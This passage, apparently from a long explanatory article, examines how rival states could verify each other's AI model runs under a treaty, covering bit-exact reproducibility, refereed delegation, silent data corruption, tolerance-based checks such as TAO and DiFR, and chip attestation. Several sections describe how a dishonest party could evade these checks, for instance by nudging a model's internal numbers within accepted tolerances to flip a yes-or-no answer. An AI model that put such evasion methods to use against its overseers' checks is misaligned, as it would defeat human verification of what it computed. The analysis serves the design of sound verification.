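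In early tests on CERN's own PCs, a few jobs in every thousand gave different results on 32-bit and 64-bit processors. The team traced the difference to the turn, then the step within the turn, and finally the operation where it began, an exponential. The two types of processor had returned values that differed in the last bit. When the team computed exponentials of a million different numbers, each pair of processor types disagreed on only between two and seven of them. But a million turns involve at least 100 billion operations, and a single disagreement is enough to send a chaotic particle onto a different path.

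The team fixed this with crlibm, a library that uses correct rounding, as RepDL does. Exponentials took about 18% longer on average than with the standard library. The team also used one compiler for both Windows and Linux and set it to avoid special instructions that only some processors have. After these changes, the only numerical differences left in their tests were a few from three failing computers.

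More than 30,000 people signed up for the project, with up to 60,000 machines. It ran each job at least three times and accepted a result only if two copies were identical. It rejected fewer than 3% of results, and McIntosh and colleagues attribute these rejections to failing computers, transmission problems and other data corruption.

Even this rule was not perfect. In *Results discrepancies*, a post on the project's message board, one of its scientists reports finding two different accepted results for the same case.

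Other volunteer projects avoid the work of making different machines agree. LHC@home distributed jobs to volunteers' computers using a system called BOINC. BOINC's *Job replication* describes three options for project managers. They can make the program produce identical bits on every machine, which is difficult and usually slows it down. They can accept nearly equal results, but this rarely suits physical simulations, where small errors grow. Or they can send all copies of a job to similar machines.

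For the third option, BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy* describes sorting computers into about 15 broad classes or 80 narrow ones and comparing results only within a class. An Italian project did this in 2014 after its Windows computers gave slightly different results from the others, although both sets were correct (valterc, 2014, *Validation problems (update)*). Like Eigen Labs' same-chip rule, this does not help a state that refuses to use its rival's chips.

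### What rivals can use

LHC@home is the closest of these precedents to mutual rerunning. It compared exact results from strangers' computers, and once the software was right, a mismatch usually meant a fault in a particular computer or its data. However, all the machines were Intel-compatible PCs, which differ from each other much less than AI chips from rival countries do. The project also had at least three copies of each result, while two states that disagree have no third copy to help show which result is wrong.

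The statistical tests are harder to apply to checks between rivals, because their designers were looking for accidental changes. Price-Broncucia and colleagues write that it seems very difficult to make a "non-contrived change" that does not affect the global averages. But a cheat would contrive a change that kept them the same, which in a climate model could mean moving rain from one region to another without changing the total.

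Suppose State A and State B compared statistics instead of exact outputs. They might each run the AI model on the same 10,000 sets of sensor reports and check that both sides' runs found a breach about equally often. State B could then falsify the only answer that mattered, the one about its own missiles, and the rate would change by just 0.01 percentage points, far too little to notice.

State B could also exploit borderline results. Two of the supercomputers that Baker and colleagues tested sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so State B could slightly alter its model, repeat the test in private, and submit only a set of runs that passed. The states could prevent this by jointly choosing the random changes to the starting conditions, as they would a seed. But State B could still make an alteration small enough to stay within the normal variation between runs, which any such test has to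 allow.

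## When two runs disagree, how is the wrong one found?

State A and State B can find out which of their two runs is wrong even without a third run to break the tie, which LHC@home had. If two runs start from the same numbers and end with different ones, there must be a first step where their results differ. Once the states have found that step, anyone can repeat it and see which state got it wrong.

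Cryptographers call this approach refereed delegation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several servers and trusts none of them. The client acts as referee and gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The researchers also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tried it on commercial cloud servers.

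### Searching a million steps

Suppose the computation takes a million steps. State A and State B agree on the contents of the computer's memory at the start, but not at the end. The referee asks each of them for a hash of the memory after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later, and if the hashes differ, the runs had already diverged by that step. Either answer rules out half of the steps, and the referee then asks about the middle of the remaining half.

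| Round | Step the referee asks about | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Match | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Differ | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Differ | 500,001 to 625,000 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 612,344 | Match | 612,345 |

Twenty halvings are enough because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A billion steps would take 30.

At the end of this search, the two states agree on the memory after step 612,344 and disagree on it after step 612,345. The referee takes the agreed memory, runs only step 612,345 of the million steps, and hashes the result. The step has only one correct outcome, so at least one of the two states' hashes must be wrong.

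State B could send false hashes during the search, but this would not help it against an honest opponent. State A sends only true hashes, so any hash that both states send is true. The search therefore always ends at a step with a true starting point, and State A's hash for the result of that step is true. State B's hash is different, so it is false.

Lying is a bigger problem when many parties take part. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) considers disputes in which parties with the same answer form a team. A saboteur could join the team with the right answer and then lose the search on purpose. To prevent this, each party must commit at the start to a single hash, computed using a structure called a Merkle tree, that covers the memory after every step. Everyone on a team has then committed to the same replies, and the referee can check each reply against the hash.

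### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree condenses a long list into one hash. A computer hashes every item, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing step until one hash, the root, is left. Eight items give eight hashes, then four, then two, then one. A change to any item changes every hash above it, including the root.

Someone who has published the root can later prove that an item is on the list without revealing the rest. They supply the item and one neighbouring hash from each level, and the checker uses these to compute the root and compare it with the published one. For a list of a million items, this takes only 20 neighbouring hashes.

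Merkle trees also make it easy to compare two lists. If the roots differ, the referee asks for the two hashes directly below each root, follows the first one that differs, and repeats this until it reaches the first differing item. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses this search to decide between two conflicting accounts of a blockchain's history.

So far, refereed delegation has been used mainly on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, and running a long computation on it is expensive because every computer has to repeat the work. Services such as Arbitrum and Optimism, which *Verde* traces back to refereed delegation, instead run the computation elsewhere and post the result. Anyone who disagrees with the result can challenge it, and a program on the blockchain acts as the referee.

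### From a training run to one operation

The protocol in *Verde* first finds the training step at which two runs diverge, and then the operation within that step. Searching an AI model's run one processor instruction at a time would be impractical, because the model takes up many gigabytes and a GPU carries out thousands of instructions at once.

In one training step, the model processes some data, and the program calculates an adjustment to the weights and applies it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the next step depends on, namely the weights and the optimiser's records. These records help set the size of each adjustment and often take up twice as much space as the weights.

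Hashing a checkpoint after every step would be too slow, because a single hash takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor for a model with eight billion weights. The parties therefore save and hash checkpoints only at a fixed number, N, of evenly spaced points in the run. If their final results differ, the referee compares all the hashes at once and finds the first interval that ends in a mismatch. The parties rerun that interval with N checkpoints inside it, and the process repeats until the interval is a single step.

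With a million steps and 100 checkpoints per level, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps, the second to 100 and the third to one. The parties rerun 10,000 steps, then 100, then the disputed one, or about 1% of the training. In general, the share they rerun is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(N - 1). More checkpoints mean less rerunning but more storage:

| Checkpoints per level | Comparisons needed to find one step in a million | Share of the training to rerun | Storage for eight billion FP32 weights |
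|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5.3% | 640 gigabytes |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% | 3.2 terabytes |

The storage figures leave out the optimiser's records, which would roughly triple them.

Both parties then repeat the disputed step and write a record of each operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication. The record identifies the operation, says where its inputs come from, and includes hashes of its inputs and outputs. The records form the bottom row of a Merkle tree, and the root of that tree is the checkpoint hash that the party sent earlier. A party therefore cannot change its story between the two phases, because the referee would get a different root. The referee looks for the first record that differs and settles the dispute in one of three ways:

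1. If the parties list different operations or connections, the referee compares them with the agreed model.
2. If they list different inputs, the referee checks where the input came from. For an input from the starting checkpoint, only the honest party can supply a Merkle proof that it belongs there. For an input from an earlier operation, the referee looks at that operation's record, which both parties have already accepted.
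3. If they list the same inputs but different outputs, the referee obtains the inputs and repeats the operation.

The referee has to run part of the model only in the third case. The largest operation in most language models is a multiplication in the attention step, and it can be split into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory. *Verde* estimates that repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

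The protocol also works for inference, with tokens in place of training steps. State A and State B should hash the model's intermediate numbers at every token, since the runs may have diverged well before the first word that differs.

This search relies on honest runs matching bit for bit, which the protocol achieves with the RepOps library. Otherwise the search would stop at the first harmless rounding difference. A similar dispute game called TAO avoids this problem by tolerating small differences.

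### What one honest party guarantees

If at least one party is honest, the referee accepts that party's output and proves that every conflicting output is wrong. If all the parties are dishonest and give different outputs, the referee still rejects all but one, but the remaining output is also wrong and there is no proof against it. If they all give the same wrong output, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

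In refereed delegation, one honest party can defeat any number of liars because the referee checks the disputed step directly. A majority vote offers less protection, because two colluding parties out of three can outvote the honest one. The service Alves and colleagues describe gives an intermediate level of protection. A single honest checker can challenge a false output, but a committee then votes on whether the challenge is right. The verdict is reliable only if honest checkers own at least two-thirds of the money that checkers have deposited.

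*Verde* says the parties should be unlikely to collude or suffer related faults, as they might if they rented the same data centre. Rival states with their own chips usually meet this condition, but not always. If State A and State B had both hidden missiles, both might prefer a finding of "no breach". They could agree to publish the same false output, which would mislead other countries that relied on the match.

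### Two states with no neutral referee

Commercial parties can appoint a referee, but two hostile states may not find one they both accept. They may not need one, because the disputed step is small enough for both states and anyone else to check.

The search can also continue inside an operation, down to a single number in the result of a matrix multiplication. The dispute about the missile limit might then narrow to one calculation, which multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers and adds the products in a set order. State A gets 1 and State B gets 1.0078125. A third government, a university or a newspaper could repeat the calculation on a laptop. State B would then have to defend a wrong answer in public, and could no longer say the model was too complicated for anyone to know who was right.

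Both states have to answer the referee's questions, so the treaty should set deadlines and say that a state that misses one loses the dispute. They also have to let outsiders see the numbers in the disputed operation, and those numbers might reveal something about the sensor reports. If the run specification requires a particular chip's arithmetic, outsiders need that chip or an emulator such as Cankaya's.

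This procedure cannot settle every dispute. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) points out that refereed delegation is meant for fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the referee can read in full. Suppose State A included a seismic report that arrived late and State B left it out. The search would trace the disagreement to the start of the run, where the model reads the input. If the run specification contains a hash of the agreed reports, the referee can check which state's file matches it. Without that hash, both runs may be correct for their own inputs, and the states would have to argue about whether the late report was genuine and should count, which rerunning the model cannot settle.

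A gap in the run specification causes the same trouble, because the disputed step may then have two defensible results.

### Chips that make mistakes

The party with the wrong result may be honest, because chips occasionally return a wrong number without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and its usual causes are manufacturing defects and ageing. Error-correcting codes protect a chip's memory, but they don't detect mistakes in its calculations.

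Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres has a defect that silently corrupts data. Across 11 types of computer, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. These are lower bounds, since the tests miss some defective chips. When Google checked the work of AI chips already known to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one every 45 days.

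At these rates, a chip defect is unlikely to cause a mistake while the model answers a single treaty question. If State A runs the model for an hour on eight chips, there is a 0.8% chance that at least one is defective, and a typical defective chip has about a 0.1% chance of making a mistake in that hour. The combined chance is less than one in 100,000, although some defective chips fail far more often than the median. If mismatches occur much more often than this, a gap in the run specification or cheating is a more likely explanation than a typical chip defect.

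Training takes far more chips and time, so corruption is almost certain at some point. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites six incidents in a 54-day training run at Meta, and one every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini models. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company now immediately repeats any suspicious-looking training step and compares checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 training steps.

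Many of these errors do little harm to the model. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits during the training of small models, and most flips had no clear effect on performance. But the final weights differed from those of an error-free run. Two states that compared hashes of trained weights would therefore see a mismatch even if the error had done no harm.

Corruption is also hard to recognise from the numbers alone. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU. About half of the wrong values were zeros. Only 1% were infinities or invalid numbers, which software can easily detect, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. The errors affected the last bits of a number more often than the first, so some would look like rounding differences.

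The wrong values often appeared at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, probably because parts of the chip share circuits. The same pattern in State B's results would suggest a defective chip, although a careful cheat could imitate it.

### Telling a fault from a lie

Each state can catch most of its own faults before it commits to an output. Tung and colleagues note that detecting an error takes two runs and correcting it takes three. The runs should be on different machines, because a defective chip may repeat its mistake but a second chip is unlikely to make the same one.

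If a mismatch still occurs and the search shows that State B was wrong, State B should rerun the model on other machines. If a defective chip caused the error, the new runs will match State A's output, and State B can withdraw its first result. If State B lied, it can also withdraw the result and blame a chip, so State A may never learn from a single mismatch whether the error was deliberate, although the false output is discarded in either case.

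State B might try to prove its innocence by handing over the defective chip. This works if the chip reliably repeats the error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes how engineers at Meta traced a fault to a processor that miscalculated powers of certain numbers. They started with 430,000 lines of code that triggered the error and cut them down to 60. An inspector could run a program that short on the suspect chip and on a healthy one.

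Many defective chips fail only some of the time. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from the data centres of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. When they replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some chips failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The model's error jumped in six of them, at different steps, and the other four looked normal. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

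Chip makers also have trouble finding faults. Google returned some of its defective chips for analysis, and the makers found nothing wrong with 36% of them, according to Mitra and colleagues. One reason is that a fault may appear only at certain voltages or temperatures. So even if State B's chip passes every test, State B may not have lied.

ByteDance now finds defective chips with a search much like the one in *Verde*. It splits the cluster into two halves that process the same data, and compares hashes at the boundaries between groups of layers. It then replays the step on the group where the hashes first differ and on a healthy group, comparing every intermediate result until it reaches the first difference. Zheng and colleagues report that this system has handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour. The search requires deterministic training, which had no measurable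 effect on speed. This shows that the search works on large training runs, although ByteDance owns all the machines and does not face an opponent trying to deceive it.

A record of many comparisons is better evidence of cheating than any single one. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents a tool that finds the exact location of an error, and suggests comparing each GPU's error rate with the rate for the whole data centre. State A and State B could do something similar by running the model on hundreds of unimportant questions, where neither has a reason to cheat, to learn how often honest mismatches occur. If State B's chips then failed mainly on questions about its own missiles, a hardware fault would be a poor explanation. It would also be suspicious if the errors kept favouring State B. If innocent faults were equally likely to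 help either side, five in a row would favour State B only once in 32 times.

### Choosing between two models

The same approach can help with an earlier disagreement about which model to use. Canetti and colleagues consider two models that predict the same thing, such as how proteins interact, when finding the true answer requires an expensive experiment. Two provers know the models and the true answers, but only one is honest. A referee has to choose the more accurate model with as few experiments as possible.

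The simplest method needs at most one experiment. The referee picks inputs at random, and each prover reports what both models predict and what the true answer is. If the two reports differ, the referee checks one of the differences. The prover who got it wrong must be dishonest, so the referee believes the other prover about everything else. The referee needs on the order of 10,000 inputs to choose a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better model's.

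This would not work directly for State B's silos, because State A doesn't know what is in them. The states could instead test the two models on reports about sites that both states have visited.

Random inputs are not much help when the models are almost equally good, because the models may disagree on only a few inputs out of an enormous number. In this case, the referee has one prover count the inputs on which the models disagree and say how many are in each half of the full list of possible inputs. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the other prover points it out. They keep splitting the half with the false count until a single input is left, which the referee can check. Once the counts are reliable, the referee can use them to draw random inputs from only those on which the models disagree, and choose the model that is right more often. With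 high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's, for example 1.1 times as high.

The referee's work stays small, but the provers may have to check every possible input, and each additional bit of input doubles the number of possibilities. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. A model that reads thousands of sensor reports has far too many possible inputs to check, so State A and State B would have to use the simpler method, which cannot reliably separate two models whose error rates are very close.

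## Must the results match exactly, or is close agreement enough?

State A and State B could agree to accept results that are close but not identical. They could then use ordinary software on different chips, and each would still catch the other if it had run a different model. But close agreement cannot confirm a yes-or-no answer when the model is almost evenly split, because a difference within the accepted margin can change the answer.

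### The case for a tolerance

Checks that allow small differences compare the numbers the model computes, such as token scores, rather than the text itself, because one changed token can alter everything after it. To keep the two runs aligned, the checker usually feeds the other party's finished text through the model instead of generating a new one.

The main advantage of accepting close agreement is that neither side has to change how it runs the model. Each state can use the fast kernels its chip maker supplies, even on chips such as the A100 and H100, whose results never matched exactly in tests by Alves and colleagues. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a checking protocol of this kind that slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

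The parties can choose the tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets it at twice the largest difference observed in honest runs. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing AI services, instead measures how far each run is from an idealised calculation in full precision. That could suit rivals because the reference would not favour either side's chips.

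### Room for a dishonest party

A dishonest state can deliberately introduce any difference that the states agree to ignore. Accidental rounding errors partly cancel out, but a cheating state can choose errors that all push the result towards the same answer.

Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* that a model's output need not be roughly correct even if every layer is correct to within a small tolerance. For any neural network, someone can build another that computes the same function but lets errors within the tolerance steer the output to any value in a set range. If State A supplied the agreed model, State B would have to consider whether State A had built it this way.

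*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a protocol can prevent small errors from adding up unnoticed. A prover convinces a verifier that a result is close to the exact answer, even though both round their numbers. The protocol sets the error allowances for all the checks together, so that a large error in the output will almost certainly exceed the allowance at every later check. The required precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The result is theoretical, and the paper reports no test on a language model.

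Unexplained variation could also carry hidden information out of a monitored data centre, and Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit this but not eliminate it.

### How TAO sets its limits

TAO checks a model one operator (a single step, such as a matrix multiplication) at a time. It uses two limits on how far an operator's output may differ when the operator is rerun.

The looser limit comes from rounding theory. In FP32, one addition is off by at most one part in 2^24. If a chip adds n numbers one after another, the error in the total is at most about (n - 1)/2^24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the limit is about 0.24.

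This worst case requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, their total grows only with the square root of the number of additions. With a probability of at least 99.93%, the total error is then below about 4√(n - 1)/2^24 times the same sum, or 0.015 in the example. Yao and colleagues use this probabilistic bound in practice.

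To set the tighter limit, they ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of NVIDIA GPU, and compared every operator's output between each pair of chips. They recorded the whole distribution of the differences, including the median and the maximum. For each measure, they took the highest value from any input and any pair of chips, then tripled it as a safety margin. If the highest median difference was 0.000002, for example, the threshold for the median is 0.000006. An output can therefore fail because a few of its numbers are far off or because many are slightly off.

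For language models, these measured thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds. The protocol uses both:

1. Before any run, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the list of operators, together with the thresholds.
2. One party runs the model and commits to the output. Anyone who reruns it and gets a difference above the thresholds can challenge the result.
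3. The first party divides the operators into groups. The challenger reruns them and picks the first group whose output exceeds its thresholds. They then divide that group, and continue until one operator is left.
4. If any number in that operator's output is outside the theoretical bound, the first party loses.
5. Otherwise, the members of a committee each rerun the operator and vote on whether the output is within the measured thresholds.

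The third step resembles the search in *Verde*, but uses thresholds instead of matching hashes. When Yao and colleagues divided the operators into two groups each round, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger needed between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once.

The committee makes TAO harder for rival states to use. One honest party is enough when results must match exactly, but TAO needs an honest majority on the committee whenever an output passes the looser test and may fail the tighter one. State A and State B would have to find outsiders they both trusted, even if each outsider only had to rerun one operator.

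### How well the limits resist cheating

Yao and colleagues tested the limits by simulating a party that knows the whole protocol. This party slightly alters the numbers inside the model to make it produce a particular wrong answer, keeping every change within the limits. They tried this on Qwen3-8B and on BERT-large, an older language model they used to sort texts into categories. The table gives the highest success rate in any group of tests.

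| Limit | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical bounds, assuming independent errors | 0% | 2.4% |
| Theoretical bounds, strict worst case | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The measured thresholds still worked when Yao and colleagues made them three times as loose. They also caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs.

The 0% offers limited reassurance, because the chosen tokens started so far behind. On Qwen3-8B, they started about 18 points below the leading token even in the easiest group, and the altered runs narrowed the gap by only about 0.8 points on average, or just over 2 with the looser thresholds. A runner-up only half a point behind, which is common in language models, might well have won.

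*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found that changes no larger than the differences between honest runs on different chips could ruin a model's output. TAO's check accepted about half of the altered runs on one of three models.

Yao and colleagues also ran their tests in FP32, whereas most language models use BF16, which rounds much more coarsely. All four of their chips came from NVIDIA, and they acknowledge that a new chip or software version may need new measurements. If State B makes its own chips, it would have to supply those measurements or let State A take them. If State B supplied them, it could exaggerate the differences to get a looser limit.

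### Checking the text token by token

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check the chosen tokens instead of every operator. They designed the method mainly for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises.

Many serving programs choose a token at random by adding noise to every token's score and picking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so if both parties use the same seed, they can choose different tokens only if their scores differ.

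Suppose State A is checking State B's text and its own run gives these totals for the next token:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| exceeded | 11.0 | 1.3 | 12.3 |
| observed | 11.5 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| abolished | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

State A would have picked "exceeded". The gap is 0 if State B's text has the same word, 0.2 if it has "observed", and 8.0 if it has "abolished". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.2 but is very unlikely to explain one of 8.0. State A averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs. It can process the finished text in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.

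Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on two types of NVIDIA chip. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens were exactly the ones the checker would have chosen. The next table shows how well the method detected four changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. The scores count only cut-offs that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

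| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention results cut to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

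The score for 4-bit weights is above 0.999 at 300 tokens if all cut-offs count, including those with more false alarms. The method missed the change in temperature on mixed chips but detected it within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same chips and software.

A second version of the method compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. However, it cannot show that the model generated the text. State B could write the answer itself, run the correct model over it, and submit numbers that match.

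Someone also has to decide which differences count as honest. One of the honest set-ups ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different serving program, and 1% of its tokens had gaps above 2.26. The equivalent figure for the model altered to use 4-bit weights was only 1.35, so the honest set-up looked worse than the altered model. Karvonen and colleagues left that set-up out of their main analysis and say that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. A customer can make that choice, but State A and State B would have reasons to prefer different answers.

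Differences in the prompt can also look like cheating. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B and found that some diverged noticeably from the reference. Two of these used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

For a treaty, the method's biggest limitation is that it judges a batch of tokens rather than a single decision. Suppose State B runs the correct model but changes one word in a 1,000-token answer, at a point where the gap is only 0.5, and then lets the model continue. This adds 0.0005 to the average gap, about a hundredth of what 4-bit weights add. The ensemble tests used in climate modelling have the same weakness.

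### A yes-or-no answer near the line

Suppose the states ask the model to reply only "breach" or "no breach". In State A's run, "breach" scores 14.0625 and "no breach" scores 14. In State B's run, the scores are reversed. Each score differs between the runs by 0.0625, a single BF16 step, so both runs would pass as valid under any reasonable tolerance for different chips, even though they give opposite answers.

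A tighter tolerance would not help, because runs on different chips can differ by this much even when nobody cheats. State A also could not tell whether a difference came from State B's chip rounding differently or from State B altering the numbers.

Exact matching would give both states the same answer, but that answer would depend on the order of addition they happened to choose. A lead of 0.0625 means the model gives one answer a probability of 51.6% and the other 48.4%. A split that close is a poor basis for accusing a state of breaking a treaty, even if the two outputs match perfectly.

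The states should therefore agree on a rule for close results before they see the reports. The simplest rule is to publish the lead along with the answer. Everyone can then see that the model was almost evenly split, but the states may still disagree about what to do, because State B would probably call any lead against it too small.

The states could instead declare "no finding" when the lead falls within a set band. If the tolerance allows the two leads to differ by up to 0.2, a band from -0.1 to 0.1 is enough to prevent opposite findings, because a lead above 0.1 and one below -0.1 would be more than 0.2 apart. But the states could still disagree at the edge of the band. If State A's lead is 0.15 and State B's is 0.05, State A finds a breach and State B declares no finding.

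Das and colleagues face a similar problem in their proofs and use two limits. The verifier must accept a result whose error is below the smaller limit, must reject one whose error is above the larger limit, and may do either in between. This works for a verifier who acts alone, but the states need a joint decision. If a breach counts only when both leads are above the band, State B can sometimes avoid one by lowering its lead within the tolerance. If one lead is enough, State A can sometimes create a breach by raising its own.

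To protect against such manipulation, the band has to extend as far as an accepted change can move the lead. If that distance were 0.8, the average shift on Qwen3-8B under TAO's measured thresholds, the states would get a finding only if the model gave one answer a probability above 69%. If it were 2.2, the probability would have to be above 90%. Some changes move the lead further than the average, so a safe band might have to be even wider.

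Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed tie-break for tokens whose scores are nearly equal, such as alphabetical order or a choice based on a public hash. This is reasonable for an unimportant word in the middle of a text. But for the final answer, alphabetical order would put "breach" before "no breach", so every near-tie would count against State B. A fairer default would be "no breach", because State A is making the accusation. The states would still have to agree on how close two scores must be for the default to apply.

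The "no finding" rule works better with exact matching. If both runs give the same bits, they give the same lead, so the states cannot disagree about whether it is inside the band. Neither state can change the lead without causing a mismatch. The states can then make the band as wide as they think the evidence requires, without widening it further to allow for differences between chips.

The lead can be misleading if the model reasons at length before it answers. A near-tie early in the text may decide which way the reasoning goes, yet the model may still give its final answer a probability of 99%. The states could check for this by running the model with 100 agreed seeds and publishing how many runs find a breach. A count of 97 would mean the answer rarely depends on chance, while 55 would be a good reason to declare no finding.

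The treaty also has to specify what happens after a "no finding" result. If nothing happens, State B benefits from every unclear case and has a reason to make the evidence harder to read. Inspecting the disputed silos after an unclear result would reduce that incentive.

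## Why rerun a computation if the chip can attest to what it ran?

Every method described so far checks a computation by repeating at least part of it. With attestation, the chip that does the work also signs a statement of what it ran. Anyone can check the signature, which takes less work than rerunning the computation and can keep the model and data private. However, relying on the signature means trusting the chip's maker and the people who can reach the machine. Since 2025, researchers have shown several times that someone with physical access can defeat the protection.

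### A signed report, step by step

Attestation uses digital signatures. A signature requires a private key, which has to stay secret, but anyone who has the matching public key can check it. Suppose State A runs the missile model on a chip that supports attestation, and State B wants to check what ran:

1. The factory gives each chip its own private key, typically by burning a pattern into tiny fuses that nobody can reset. The maker issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. State B has to trust the maker and the factory not to keep a copy of the private key or certify a fake chip.
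2. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of system software before running it and stores the hashes where later software can't change them. State B has to trust the built-in code that does the first hashing and the circuits that protect the results.
3. State B sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the stored hashes. The number prevents State A from passing off an old report as new. State B has to trust that State A, which owns the chip, has not extracted the key.
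4. State B checks the certificate against the maker's own public key, then checks the report against the certificate. It also compares the hashes with the maker's list of approved software. State B has to trust the maker to guard its signing key and to refuse any government that asks for a false certificate.

Such a report covers only the system software. To tie an output to a model, that software also has to hash the weights and the input, and the chip has to sign those hashes together with the output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, calls the result a workload certificate and notes that a limited version is already open source. The paper also describes secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved system software. This might prevent a state from deleting an inconvenient certificate or avoiding its creation.

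### Confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips

Companies mostly use attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. The computation runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that cloud customers use these environments to hide their computations from the cloud company and to get a signed statement that their code ran.

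NVIDIA has supported confidential computing on its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU relies on a second trusted environment on the server's main processor, which is usually made by Intel or AMD. State B would therefore have to trust at least two chip makers. Intel (2026) promotes its TDX Connect feature for protecting AI work from end to end across such a system.

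Customers can turn on NVIDIA's protection with a single command and without changing their applications, but checking how it works is much harder. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct the system's design for their study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* because some components are proprietary and some functions are undocumented. A state that wanted to rely on NVIDIA's reports would have the same difficulty unless NVIDIA gave it the missing documents.

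### What attestation can do that rerunning cannot

With attestation, only one party has to run the model. This saves little computation if the parties ask one treaty question a year, but it would save a lot under a rule that covered every answer from a large data centre. That party can also use its fastest kernels and any batch size, since nobody will compare its output with a second run.

The greater advantage is that each side can keep its data secret. State A might refuse to hand over a satellite image that reveals how good its cameras are. The RAND paper describes how confidential computing could help. Each side encrypts its data so that only one program, which both have inspected, can use it on particular hardware. The hardware runs the program and signs the result without showing either side the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic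 and OpenMined, running confidential safety tests on a model.

Much of the hardware already exists, both inside and outside the United States. The RAND paper lists Huawei and Google among the companies that have built or announced some form of confidential computing for AI chips. It also says that features inside a chip could give the most direct view of what the chip does, whereas a verifier using outside devices, such as power meters, has to infer it.

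Even so, the paper does not expect the security features of current or next-generation AI chips to be robust. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Leading AI chips also lack a separate region reserved for security functions, which many experts interviewed for the paper recommended. Makers can fix some flaws with an update, but others are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

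Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, are more optimistic about what states could build. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Under their plan, states would install simpler devices made only for verification, rather than rely on the attestation features of existing GPUs, and would build a data centre that both sides had inspected.

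### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

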